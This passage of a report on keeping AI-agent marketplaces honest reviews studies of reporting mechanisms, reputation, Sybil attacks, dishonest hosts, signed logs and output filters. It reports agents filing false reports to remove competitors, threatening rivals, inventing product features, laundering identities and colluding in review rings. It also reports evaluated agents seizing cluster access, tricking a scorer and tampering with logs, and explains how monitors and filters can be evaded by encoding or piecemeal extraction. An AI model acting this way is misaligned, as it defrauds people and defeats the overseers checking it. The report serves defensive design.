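The finetuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot markets they also filed many more false reports. The platform therefore removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, and their instructions told them to follow the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to report a third agent.

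In the fishery, unlike the social media market, an agent gains most by removing the competitors that break the rules. An honest advertiser takes votes just as a dishonest one does, so removing either helps a competitor. But an agent that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone, while one that fishes moderately does little harm. The finetuned bad agents mostly reported the greedy fishers, and these reports were mostly accurate. Self-interest can therefore produce honest reports if the offence hurts the agent that reports it.

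This did not hold for agents with hostile instructions. Even those told only to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the finetuned agents. The platform removed most of the agents within three rounds. A market designer who relies on self-interest to keep reports honest therefore has to assume that agents understand their interests and act on them.

Some of the "false" reports were probably true. Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if a language-model judge had found no violation by the target. When they checked this judge against a more expensive one, the second found violations by 110 of the 389 chatbot agents that the first had cleared. The chatbot prompts also told every agent, good or bad, to think about both its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent, which may have suggested a connection between the two. But neither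 problem easily explains why bad agents filed so many more false reports than good ones, and the same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment with a different model.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms, starting with the one that had failed:

1. **Remove on report.** The platform removes any agent that another agent reports.
2. **Verify first.** A small language model reads the rules, the target's last three rounds of activity and the reason for the report. The platform removes the target only if this verifier finds a clear violation.
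3. **Punish rejected reporters.** The verifier checks each report, and the platform removes the reporter if the verifier rejects it.
4. **Weight by reputation.** Each agent has a reputation for accurate reporting. When it reports a target, its reputation is added to the target's "suspiciousness" score. The verifier acts only when this score reaches two-thirds, after which the score returns to zero and the reputations of everyone who reported the target go up or down.
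5. **Escalate the cost of false reports.** This works like the fourth mechanism, but each rejected report carries more weight in the reporter's reputation than the one before.

If reports are only verified, a liar can try again in the next round. Punishing agents whose reports are rejected stops this, but an honest agent that makes one mistake receives the same penalty as a habitual liar. The last two mechanisms use an agent's whole record to tell the two apart.

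An agent's reputation, ρ, depends on *v*, the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld, and *f*, the number it has rejected:

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + φ(*f*))

Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, as though every agent started with two upheld reports and one rejected report. A new agent's reputation is therefore 2/3, just enough for its first report to trigger a check. The function φ(*f*) sets the penalty for rejected reports. The symmetric version, used in the fourth mechanism, gives upheld and rejected reports equal weight. An asymmetric version counts each rejected report as *k* reports, with *k* set to 3. The escalating version counts the first rejected report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on.

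Suppose an agent has filed four valid reports and four false ones, and the verifier judged them all correctly.

| Version | Penalty φ(*f*) | Reputation after four valid and four false reports | Valid reports needed to offset four false ones | Most false reports possible among 300 without falling below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | *f* | 6/11 = 0.55 | 8 | 100 |
| Asymmetric | 3*f* | 6/19 = 0.32 | 24 | 42 |
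| Escalating | 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2 | 6/37 = 0.16 | 60 | 9 |

Under the symmetric version, an agent can file one false report for every two valid ones and keep a newcomer's standing forever. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. The asymmetric version makes this harder, but an agent that lies half the time still settles at a reputation of 0.25. Under the escalating version, the reputation of any agent that keeps filing the same share of false reports eventually falls towards zero. An agent with a reputation of 0.16 would have to report the same target in five different rounds to trigger a check without help from others.

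This also affects honest agents because the formula treats mistakes the same as lies. If the verifier rejects 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls to about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. This decline hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but a permanent market would need to let old rejections expire.

### No mechanism won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism in 12 settings, one for each pairing of the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. They scored each mechanism on how well it removed agents that had broken a rule while keeping those that had not. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns of figures are for finetuned bad agents.

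| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Verify first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Punish rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Weight by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Escalate the cost of false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

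The escalating mechanism came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Punishing rejected reporters came first more often, but only with agents whose instructions encouraged false reports. Those agents lied so often that the mechanism quickly removed them. But the same mechanism did worse than chance against finetuned chatbots, because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes and for the verifier's errors. A platform that doesn't know what kind of deceptive agent it will face should therefore prefer the escalating mechanism.

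Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran the escalating mechanism with half as many repetitions, its score in the social media market was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The mechanism's lowest score across settings is a better reason to choose it than its exact rank in any one setting.

In these mechanisms, agents watch and accuse each other, but a central verifier decides which accusations are true and the platform removes the offenders. An accusation only triggers a check, even if the accuser has a perfect reputation. The experiment therefore supports using peers as a source of evidence while leaving the verdict and the penalty to someone who isn't competing with them. Ye and Steinhardt did not test what happens if an agent deceives the verifier.

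### When the platform cannot check a complaint

A verifier can check an advertisement for banned claims, but it cannot check whether a parcel contains the promised sensors. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this problem in a market where language-model merchants wrote product listings and the platform saw only how many buyers complained. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, even though they had been instructed to be honest.

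The platform could lower a merchant's rating in proportion to its complaints, but some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so honest merchants would suffer too. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a tolerance τ:

penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the merchant's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The term λ*r* makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, because buyers check their claims less closely and so complain about fewer of their lies. In the experiment, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6, so the penalty for excess complaints was about 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero.

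This rule protected buyers and spared honest merchants in simulations with four models. But the mistaken complaints in those simulations came from satisfied buyers at a steady rate. An honest seller with five mistaken complaints on 100 orders is within the tolerance, but if a competitor places ten more orders and complains about all of them, the complaint rate rises to nearly 14 per cent and the seller loses part of its rating. The platform also estimates the tolerance from the complaint rates of apparently honest merchants, and this method requires them to be the largest group.

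The penalty reduced the dishonest merchants' sales, but lost sales alone did not reliably make their agents honest. The agents fabricated far less when, after each drop in their rating, a note from added software also prompted them to reconsider what might have caused it, but a dishonest owner has no reason to install such software.

### Fake customers and real alliances

The competitor's ten orders would look suspicious if they all came from one account, so it might use ten accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same Sybil attack with praise instead of complaints, where three of an agent's identities recommend a fourth. Identities can be very easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but 80 favourable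 opinions could all come from one owner. In ERC-8004's reputation registry, Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers on each ledger as probable Sybils, mainly because the same accounts had funded them.

A better reputation formula cannot fully solve this problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises two results from the 2000s. Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that no "symmetric" reputation formula, meaning one that uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all accounts alike, is safe from these attacks. An attacker can copy the whole pattern with fake accounts, and the formula will then rate the best fake account as highly as the best real one.

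Some asymmetric formulas are safe because they start from accounts that a particular buyer already trusts. Suppose a buyer trusts a wholesaler that is willing to risk $100 on a firm called B. B could create a thousand fake customers to praise a fake seller, but the buyer's trust can reach them only through the wholesaler's link to B, so it can't exceed $100. *AgentValve* (2026) applies this kind of limit to payments between agents.

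*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from payments instead of reviews, starting from each buyer's existing contacts. It uses 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulates attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating these ratings cost an attacker 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends sellers used by similar buyers. However, the average transaction was worth only about nine cents, and an attacker might pay the full cost of manipulation to win a single $10,000 order.

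Limits on fake accounts do not stop real agents from forming alliances. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) gives an example from outside trade, in which 50 language-model agents submitted research papers and reviewed each other's work. Two groups of five had formed rings whose members could favour one another. Ring members sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75 to 80 per cent of cases when they had the chance, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for other reviewers. All the reviewers were separate agents with real work to submit, so a check for duplicate identities would not have detected the rings.

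### The price of a new name

Trust that spreads from known contacts also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because nobody has dealt with them yet. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that this disadvantage is hard to avoid when anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name.

In one model, players meet a random partner each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get one point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets two points and the other player loses one. Everyone can see what each name has done. If players cannot change names, they can cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who defected in the last round, so a player gains nothing overall by defecting. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and receive the same welcome as any other newcomer.

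The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection. This works in theory, but one malicious player or one accidental defection would then end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier arrangement is to let established players take advantage of newcomers at first, so that a cheat that changes its name has to go through this treatment again.

These dues reduce total welfare. If a share α of players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about

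1 − α/(2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, distrust of newcomers causes a loss of about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. When players can easily replace their names, newcomers therefore face distrust even if they are all honest.

Ye and Steinhardt's reporting mechanisms impose no such dues on newcomers. A liar whose reputation had fallen to 0.16 could return under a new name with a reputation of 0.67, and its next report would immediately trigger a check. This problem didn't arise in their simulations because they had no newcomers.

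An entry fee could replace the dues. In the sensor sale, a seller gains $8,000 more by cheating than by delivering. If it could cheat once under each name, the fee for a new name would have to be at least $8,000 to deter cheating, which is the profit on four honest orders. A large firm could afford this, but a small supplier that expected only three orders would stay out. Friedman and Resnick likewise object that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats keeps out honest players with less money.

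"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends giving each person a single identifier for each market, which the person can never replace. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other traders can verify the signature without learning the owner's real name. This removes the need to distrust newcomers and preserves their privacy. But someone still has to confirm that each applicant is a different person, so the market depends on the central authority that Douceur found necessary to stop one party from posing as many. Software agents make this check harder, since one firm can legitimately own thousands.

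### What language-model sellers say they would do

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether language-model agents would exploit easily replaced names and other weaknesses in reputation systems. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could make $6 by advertising a poor product as good, compared with $4 from selling a good one.

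In each round, the researchers asked the sellers hypothetical questions and kept the answers out of the sellers' memories. When the question described a seller with many bad reviews that could take a new identity, the sellers chose the new identity in 63.4 per cent of cases. When asked what they would do in a final round after which their reputation would disappear, they always chose to sell poor products.

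The question about identity described the seller as having committed fraud before and offered only two answers, so the 63.4 per cent measures how sellers answered a leading question. Lei and colleagues report that some sellers re-entered the market with a clean record, but answers to a hypothetical question can't show how often this happened.

Sellers could then back a claim with a deposit. A buyer could challenge a false claim for $1, and a seller caught falsely claiming that a product was good lost $8. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, lying earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly when *p* is above 1/4. With deposits, sales of falsely advertised products fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, although total sales rose.

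This comparison puts reputation at a disadvantage, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale and a bad rating therefore never reduced a seller's income. Only about 13 per cent of sales in the market without deposits were fraudulent, although a purely selfish seller would have lied about every product. Deposits helped much less when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices. There were then 8.0 false sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without.

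The deposits did not rely on a record of the seller's past, so a seller could not escape the penalty by changing its name afterwards. But the program settled every challenge correctly because it already stored each product's quality. A buyer who challenged a real batch of sensors would need somebody to test them, and both the buyer and the seller would have to accept the result.

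## What happens when the arbiter cheats or is attacked

If a host holds the buyer's $10,000, the seller can't steal it, but the host could. Enforcement by the environment may therefore only mean that agents have to trust the arbiter instead of each other. The earlier experiments didn't test this, because their markets and towns all ran on honest programs.

### A town with a dishonest host

In a fourth study of CoordX World, the simulated town with crime, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and Organisation C had four, including Anchor, the main offender in the earlier studies. In the instructions, the researchers assured every agent that the system refused crimes and that the record would prove any crime an agent reported.

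The study compared two ways of keeping that assurance:

- **Central host.** Organisation C ran the program that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report.
- **Shared record.** Each organisation checked signed entries for itself. An agent's action took effect only if every organisation except its own admitted the action. A report succeeded only if organisations other than the accused agent's found the crime in the record.

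Each version ran five times with an honest Organisation C and five times with a dishonest one. The dishonest C skipped the check for its own agents and deleted their crimes from the log it held. Every four game hours, one of its agents also falsely accused a random member of A or B of intimidation.

| Version | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
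| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Under the cheating host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed. It upheld every false report, and each one led to a penalty for an innocent agent. The cheating also harmed C's own members, who were the victims of 39 of Anchor's crimes and filed 15 of the rejected complaints.

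With the shared record, C's checker declared its agents' crimes valid in 79 cases, and A and B rejected all of them. The false reports failed because the honest organisations found no record of the reported crimes.

An honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record did, so the extra work of joint checking is worthwhile only if the parties have reason to doubt the host or cannot tell whether it is honest.

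### The victims kept complaining

The agents of A and B kept reporting crimes after their reports had failed and did not strike back, contrary to what Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected. They suffered 11 crimes and filed 3 complaints on the first day, then suffered 21 crimes and filed 24 complaints, some as witnesses, on the second. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents under the cheating host and 6 under the honest one. No agent proposed removing a member of C from the town, although the rules allowed it.

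Language-model agents may still be able to recognise a corrupt arbiter, since the runs lasted only two game days and the agents were told that reporting worked. But a firm shouldn't rely on its purchasing agent to notice the corruption. It can use ordinary code to count verdicts instead. If an honest arbiter would uphold nine in ten of the firm's genuine complaints, it would reject five in a row only once in 100,000 times.

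### What the study left out

Hyland-Wood and colleagues scripted the cheating, so the main results followed from the design. The host upheld all 55 false reports because it was programmed to. They therefore listed these outcomes in advance as checks on the set-up and kept their hypotheses for the agents' reactions. The study clearly shows how a host can cheat, but we can learn little from it about how often hosts would do so or how well they would hide it. A real host would probably cheat rarely, in cases where the victim had little evidence.

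The study also compared two extremes. In one, a central host kept the only log and agents did not sign their actions. A host could instead require signatures and give every organisation a copy of the log. The copies would not have stopped Anchor, but they would have exposed the deletions. Signatures would have made a false accusation easy to spot, because the host could not have produced an entry signed by the accused agent. Many firms might find this cheaper than checking every action jointly.

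Even with the shared record, one simulation engine carried out the actions that the organisations had approved. If C had run that engine, C could have ignored their verdicts. In the sensor sale, all the parties might agree from the record that the seller should receive $10,000, but a bank would still have to transfer the money. A smart contract can make the payment itself if the money is held on a ledger, but it cannot move the sensors.

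Nobody attacked the protocol. The agents could use only the town's tools, none of which could alter the engine or the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have analysed CoordX themselves and plan an outside security audit before its public release.

### One refusal can stop everyone

The shared record kept out C's crimes because A and B both had to approve any action by C. The same rule lets any one organisation block the others. If C had refused every action by A and B, or switched off its checker, their agents could not have acted. C did neither because the researchers had it judge the other organisations' actions honestly.

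If the buyer, the seller and the carrier adopt this rule for the sensor sale, the seller's request for its $10,000 needs approval from both the buyer and the carrier. Once the sensors arrive, the buyer could refuse to approve the payment unless the seller gave it $1,000 back.

Requiring fewer approvals makes blocking harder but theft easier. Let *m* be the number of parties that judge an action, leaving out the one that proposed it. Let *k* be the number of approvals needed and *f* the largest number of judges that may be dishonest. A forbidden action can succeed if the dishonest judges can supply all *k* approvals, so safety requires *f* < *k*. A permitted action is sure to succeed only if the honest judges can supply *k* approvals without help, so continued operation requires *k* ≤ *m* − *f*. Together, these conditions give

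*f* < *k* ≤ *m* − *f*

which is possible only if *m* is at least 2*f* + 1. Tolerating one dishonest judge therefore takes three judges.

| Judges of the seller's request | Approvals needed | Can one dishonest judge release the money wrongly? | Can one dishonest judge block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and carrier | 2 | No | Yes |
| Buyer and carrier | 1 | Yes | No |
| Buyer, carrier and independent inspector | 2 | No | No |

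The inspector protects both firms if it is independent of them and of the carrier. If the carrier and the inspector both collude with the seller, they can release the money without a delivery.

An honest judge can also fail by going offline. If each judge is online 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, a rule that needs approval from both of two judges works about 98 per cent of the time. A rule that needs approval from all nine other members of a ten-firm group works about 91 per cent of the time, and one that needs approval from any two of three judges works 99.97 per cent of the time.

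A false refusal is easy to expose, because anyone with the same readable record can work out the right verdict. Silence is harder to judge, since a firm that is stalling looks the same as one whose computer has crashed. The parties could treat silence as approval after a day, but an attacker could then obtain a firm's approval by knocking its computer offline. Treating silence as refusal is usually safer for an irreversible payment, but if the request is to keep a building's heating on, a long delay could do more harm than a mistaken approval.

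Deadlines give one party a similar power. *CoordX Types* describes a tender in which a named timekeeper signs a closing entry that lists the offers it has received, and the lowest of those offers wins. The timekeeper could favour a supplier by leaving out a rival's lower offer, or hold up the tender by never closing it. Everyone can see who signed the closing entry but cannot tell from the record whether the missing offer reached the timekeeper in time.

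### When honest checkers disagree

Joint checking also depends on honest parties reaching the same verdict, which is difficult if they use different software. In the first test of Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), Ghosh checked 879 messages with two programs that shared no code, and the programs disagreed on five. All five involved numbers such as 1e400 (1 followed by 400 zeros), which are too large for the usual number format. Some software reads such a number as infinity, while other software reports an error. Ghosh changed the rules to reject these numbers, and the programs then agreed on all 926 messages in the second test.

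If a group requires unanimous approval, an attacker could send a message like this to make honest firms block a transaction unintentionally. The firms could avoid such disagreements by all running the same program, but they would share its bugs, so if one firm wrongly approved a forbidden action, they all would. *CoordX Types* tries to get the benefits of both approaches by letting parties choose between different implementations and testing each against a common set of examples. That helps only with the kinds of input the examples cover.

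### Agents that attack the checker

Even if a host's operator is honest, an attacker who takes over the host's computers can approve, delete and convict just as Organisation C did.

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also tried to trick the evaluation's scorer and tamper with logs.

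A marketplace should assume that a capable agent may try to change the verdict instead of meeting the rule. The checker and its keys need to be on systems the agents cannot reach. The log does too, because it is weak evidence of what an agent did if that agent can edit it.

Secrecy gives a checker only limited protection. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kutasov and colleagues in which a monitor made an agent redo suspicious actions and passed critical ones to a trusted model. The monitor raised a measure of safety from 50 to 96 per cent. Attackers did much better when they could simulate the monitor or knew when it would intervene, but passing every critical action to the trusted model still worked. In the sensor sale, the host should therefore check every release of money, since a seller might learn to predict occasional inspections.

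Sharing the work among several organisations makes theft harder. If the buyer and the carrier must both approve a payment, an attacker has to take over both checkers to release the money wrongly. But an attacker who only wants to stop the sale needs to disable just one.

### The keeper of the log

A design can protect the verdict and still depend on a single source of evidence. In PCM, that source is the signer, which holds the keys and keeps the log of what an agent did. Ghosh acknowledges that PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer and doesn't remove the need for it.

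PCM v0.1 uses one key to sign an agent's messages, the permissions behind them and the summaries of the log. A thief with that key could forge all three. A receiver that learns of the theft can remove the key from its trusted list. It will then reject everything signed with that key, including genuine messages, and must reconsider whatever it has accepted since the theft. Ghosh leaves a separate key for messages and permissions, and a schedule for replacing keys, to a later version.

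Receivers can catch some of a signer's mistakes by repeating its checks. To imitate a faulty signer, Ghosh used the genuine key to sign 11 permissions that the signer should have refused. The receivers rejected all 11 because they compared the terms themselves. But they can't check past events this way, so if the signer records that a test passed, a receiver has no independent way to find out whether it did.

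The signer in turn relies on the programs that run an agent's tools. If one of these programs recorded a web request under the name of a command-line tool, a successful request could count as proof that a software test had passed. PCM's rules forbid this mislabeling, but a receiver cannot detect it from a correctly signed record.

Whoever distributes records can also mislead people by leaving some out. The booking system in *From Conversations to Commitments* uses the AT Protocol, which was designed for social networks without a shared operator. Each account keeps signed records in its own repository, and services called relays collect them. A relay's operator chooses which repositories to collect from. The operator cannot forge a hotel's signed confirmation but can omit the hotel, and agents that depend on that relay may never find it. Using several competing relays reduces this risk. Account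 holders can also change their repositories, and the protocol doesn't guarantee a complete archive, so firms should keep their own copies of any records they may need in a dispute.

### What an outside witness can catch

A dishonest logging service can show different histories to different people. Suppose the seller has 500 sensors left. The service could show each of two buyers a log that reserves all 500 for that buyer. Each log would have valid signatures and matching fingerprints, so neither buyer could detect the fraud alone.

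An outside witness is a computer, run by another organisation, that countersigns the log's summaries. It stores the summaries it has signed and refuses to sign any new one that contradicts them. If it has signed a summary of a log whose thousandth entry reserves the sensors for the first buyer, it will not sign a summary of a version of the log with a different thousandth entry, and it can check this without interpreting either entry.

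The buyers must also require enough witnesses. If there are two witnesses and each buyer accepts either one's signature, the service can show each witness a different log, and both will sign honestly. Suppose there are *w* witnesses, of which *d* may be dishonest, and each log needs *s* signatures. Honest witnesses sign only one of two conflicting logs, while dishonest ones can sign both. The service therefore cannot get enough signatures for both logs if

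2*s* > *w* + *d*

If one of four witnesses is dishonest, each log needs three signatures, which the three honest witnesses can supply even if the dishonest one refuses to sign. Requiring all four signatures would let that witness block every new summary.

In PCM, receivers can require witnesses' signatures on the summaries that support evidence. A thief with the signer's key would then have to persuade the witnesses to accept a false history, and the honest signer's next summary would reveal the conflict. But witnesses don't countersign messages or permissions, so the thief could still forge a refund request with a false permission if the receiver didn't also demand evidence from the log.

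Witnesses also cannot tell whether an entry is true or whether the log is complete. In Study 4, a witness could have exposed the deletion of Anchor's crimes only if the host had logged them and obtained a countersignature before deleting them. If the host had never recorded the crimes, there would have been no earlier version to compare with the current log.

### When a signature scheme fails

Witnesses, signers and shared records all depend on signatures that nobody can forge. If an attacker can forge one, having several parties check it adds no protection, because they all run the same test and accept the same forgery. In the sensor sale, an attacker who could sign in the carrier's name could fake the delivery scan, and every computer running the escrow contract would release the money.

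Signature schemes rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI systems are now helping to find faster solutions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

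HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a secret key, an attacker repeatedly solves smaller problems within the lattice. The new attack roughly halves the size of these problems. The time to solve them grows exponentially with their size, so halving the size reduces the total time to about its square root. An attack that once took 2¹²⁸ steps would then take about 2⁶⁴. At a billion billion steps a second, the time would fall from 11 trillion years to 18 seconds.

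The attack affected no systems in use, so HAWK failed at the stage when failure does least harm. Older schemes can fail while people still rely on them. RSA, a widely used older scheme, is no longer considered safe with 1024-bit keys, and NIST's rules for US government systems have barred new signatures with such keys since the end of 2013. A marketplace that still accepts these keys to support old software should stop.

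Using two unrelated signature schemes reduces the risk, because a forger has to break both. Ghosh lets a log require a second signature on each summary, made with SLH-DSA, a standard that relies on hash functions instead of lattices, so an attack like the one on HAWK would not carry over to it. However, the second signature covers only the summaries, so an attacker who broke the main scheme could still forge messages and permissions.

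A broken signature scheme also casts doubt on old records, since an order dated March could have been forged in November. But if the buyer, the seller and a witness have all held copies of the same signed order since March, nobody could have forged it in November.

Replacing a scheme is easier with one arbiter than with many. A host can change its software in a day and require new keys from its customers. The members of a shared record must all agree to switch, and a member that can block other actions may be able to block this one too. Administrators who can replace a contract could act faster, but they could also misuse that power. Firms that share a record should agree in advance who may declare a scheme broken, how members will replace their keys, and what happens to payments pending when the scheme fails.

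## Rules that no machine can check completely

An arbiter can enforce only the rules it can check, even if it is honest and its signatures have not been broken. A program can enforce a limit of two calls to the transfer tool by counting the calls. Checking whether a seller has misled a buyer is hard, because it depends on what the buyer already believes and what the seller has left out. The case for outside enforcement is therefore stronger when traders can turn more of what they care about into rules that a program can check.

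### Format, position and count

*CoordX Types* describes a language for writing only rules that a program can check. The entries in a CoordX record form a tree, and each new entry goes beneath an earlier one. A "type" is the document that holds the rules for a record.

A type can specify the format of an entry. A transfer might require a whole number of dollars and a named recipient, and allow an optional note, so an entry with a word as its amount would fail. A type can also specify an entry's position, for example by allowing a shipping notice only beneath a payment. One published type accepts approvals of a document only from named people in a set order. A rule can also count, add up and compare the entries above the new one, so it can refuse a transfer that already has two transfers above it.

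Even that counting rule has the gap that lets a buyer spend the same $10,000 twice. After making one transfer, an agent can post two more side by side beneath it. Both pass because each has only one transfer above it, so the agent makes three transfers in total.

The checks always finish because the language leaves out the features that let a program run forever. An ordinary program can repeat a step until some condition holds, which may never happen. In CoordX, every loop runs through a list that is complete before the loop starts, and no function can call itself. If there are 40 earlier transfers, the loop runs 40 times and stops. Mathematicians call the functions that such loops can compute primitive recursive. Checks can still be slow because nested loops multiply the work, so the parties should examine how long a type's checks can take before they adopt the type.

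Suppose the seller's agent writes, "Nine of our last ten customers ordered again within a month." The sentence is true, but the customers ordered again because the first batch failed. The message has the right format and position, and the figures match the record. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a type can establish who called which tool and how often, but not whether a message misleads its reader. The firms could add a rule requiring sellers to publish their return rates, which would expose this trick, but the seller could still look for another.

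### Why a filter for meaning cannot be perfect

A more sophisticated filter might try to judge what messages mean. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no such filter can be complete. They were writing about AI companies trying to stop users from getting harmful text out of a language model, but much of their argument applies to any filter between a sender and a recipient.

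Language models can write programs, and whether a program is harmful depends on what it does. Infinitely many different texts can produce the same behaviour. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Therefore, no filter can correctly sort every program as harmful or harmless.

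Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers. A designer can also avoid the problem by refusing every program that the filter cannot verify, which is safe but excludes many harmless programs. CoordX does something similar by accepting only rules written in its restricted language.

Their other main argument covers messages of limited length, and so applies to real systems. It has four premises:

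1. If the rules forbid a message, they also forbid a coded version that the recipient can decode.
2. The sender can put its message into any code the recipient asks for.
3. The filter sees only the finished message and does not know which codes the recipient can read.
4. The rules forbid some messages and permit others.

Suppose a market forbids price-fixing. One seller's agent may not tell another "Raise it to $12,000", but it may say "The parcel came on Tuesday". The two agents could have a code in which the parcel sentence means "Raise it to $12,000". A filter that checks their messages cannot rule this out, so it has to block the parcel sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted message, so the filter must either block all messages, including those the rules permit, or allow all of them.

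The weak step in the argument is inferring that a filter must block any message that could be a code. That follows only if the filter must never let a forbidden message through. A market that tolerates some risk can allow remarks about parcels, because most of them really are about parcels. The theorem rules out a perfect filter but does not show how often a good one would fail. It also does not cover filters that see the instructions given to the sender as well as its output, or filters that examine a model's internal workings.

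The argument also assumes that the sender and recipient are working together, so it poses a serious problem for rules against collusion but a less serious one for rules against fraud. A seller that wants to deceive a buyer must write something the buyer understands, so it cannot hide the lie in a private code.

Fraud can also exploit filters that judge each message separately, a weakness Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic. A user who wants a program that steals passwords can ask for three harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations: an email inviting somebody to download a file, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Even a filter that permits only two answers lets a user extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 answers. The user has to know how to assemble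 the pieces, which limits the attack in practice. A seller can send a buyer five true messages that together suggest something false, and such a filter will pass all five. The most damaging attack on Ng and Shen's simulated market similarly combined true trades with claims about motives that nobody could check.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that model providers should treat this as a computer security problem and limit what an untrusted party can do. In the sensor sale, a host that holds the $10,000 until delivery limits the damage from a misleading message without having to interpret the message.

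### Why contracts have gaps

Traders dealt with incomplete rules long before they had software agents. Suppose the sensors arrive on day four but run an older version of their software, a case the agreement doesn't cover. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that contracts between people usually leave such cases open, and perhaps have to. They compare these contracts to the goals that designers give AI systems, which also fail to specify the right behaviour in every situation.

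Incomplete contracts work among people because courts and social norms fill the gaps. A judge can ask what a reasonable buyer would have expected, and a seller may replace the sensors without being asked, to protect its reputation. A smart contract checks only that the scan has arrived, so it pays whichever software the sensors run. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to work out how AI could reproduce the human reasoning that connects a contract to these outside institutions.

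Longer contracts would help only up to a point. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) collects several reasons from economics. Both parties may know a fact that neither can prove to a court. Some events are too unlikely to be worth a clause, or too complex to describe. Enforcing a clause may cost more than it saves. Sometimes the parties prefer vague terms because these leave them room to adapt, which supports the earlier argument for letting agents make exceptions.

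### The loss that a contract cannot remove

Suppose the seller can test the sensors before shipping them. Testing costs the seller $500 and saves the buyer $1,500 in failures, but nobody can verify whether the seller did it. The buyer therefore has to pay the same amount either way, so a selfish seller skips the test, and the two firms together end up $1,000 worse off than if the seller had tested.

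Huang and colleagues generalise this kind of loss. They use "mechanism" for any set of rules, payments and penalties that a designer might impose. The loss under a mechanism *M* is

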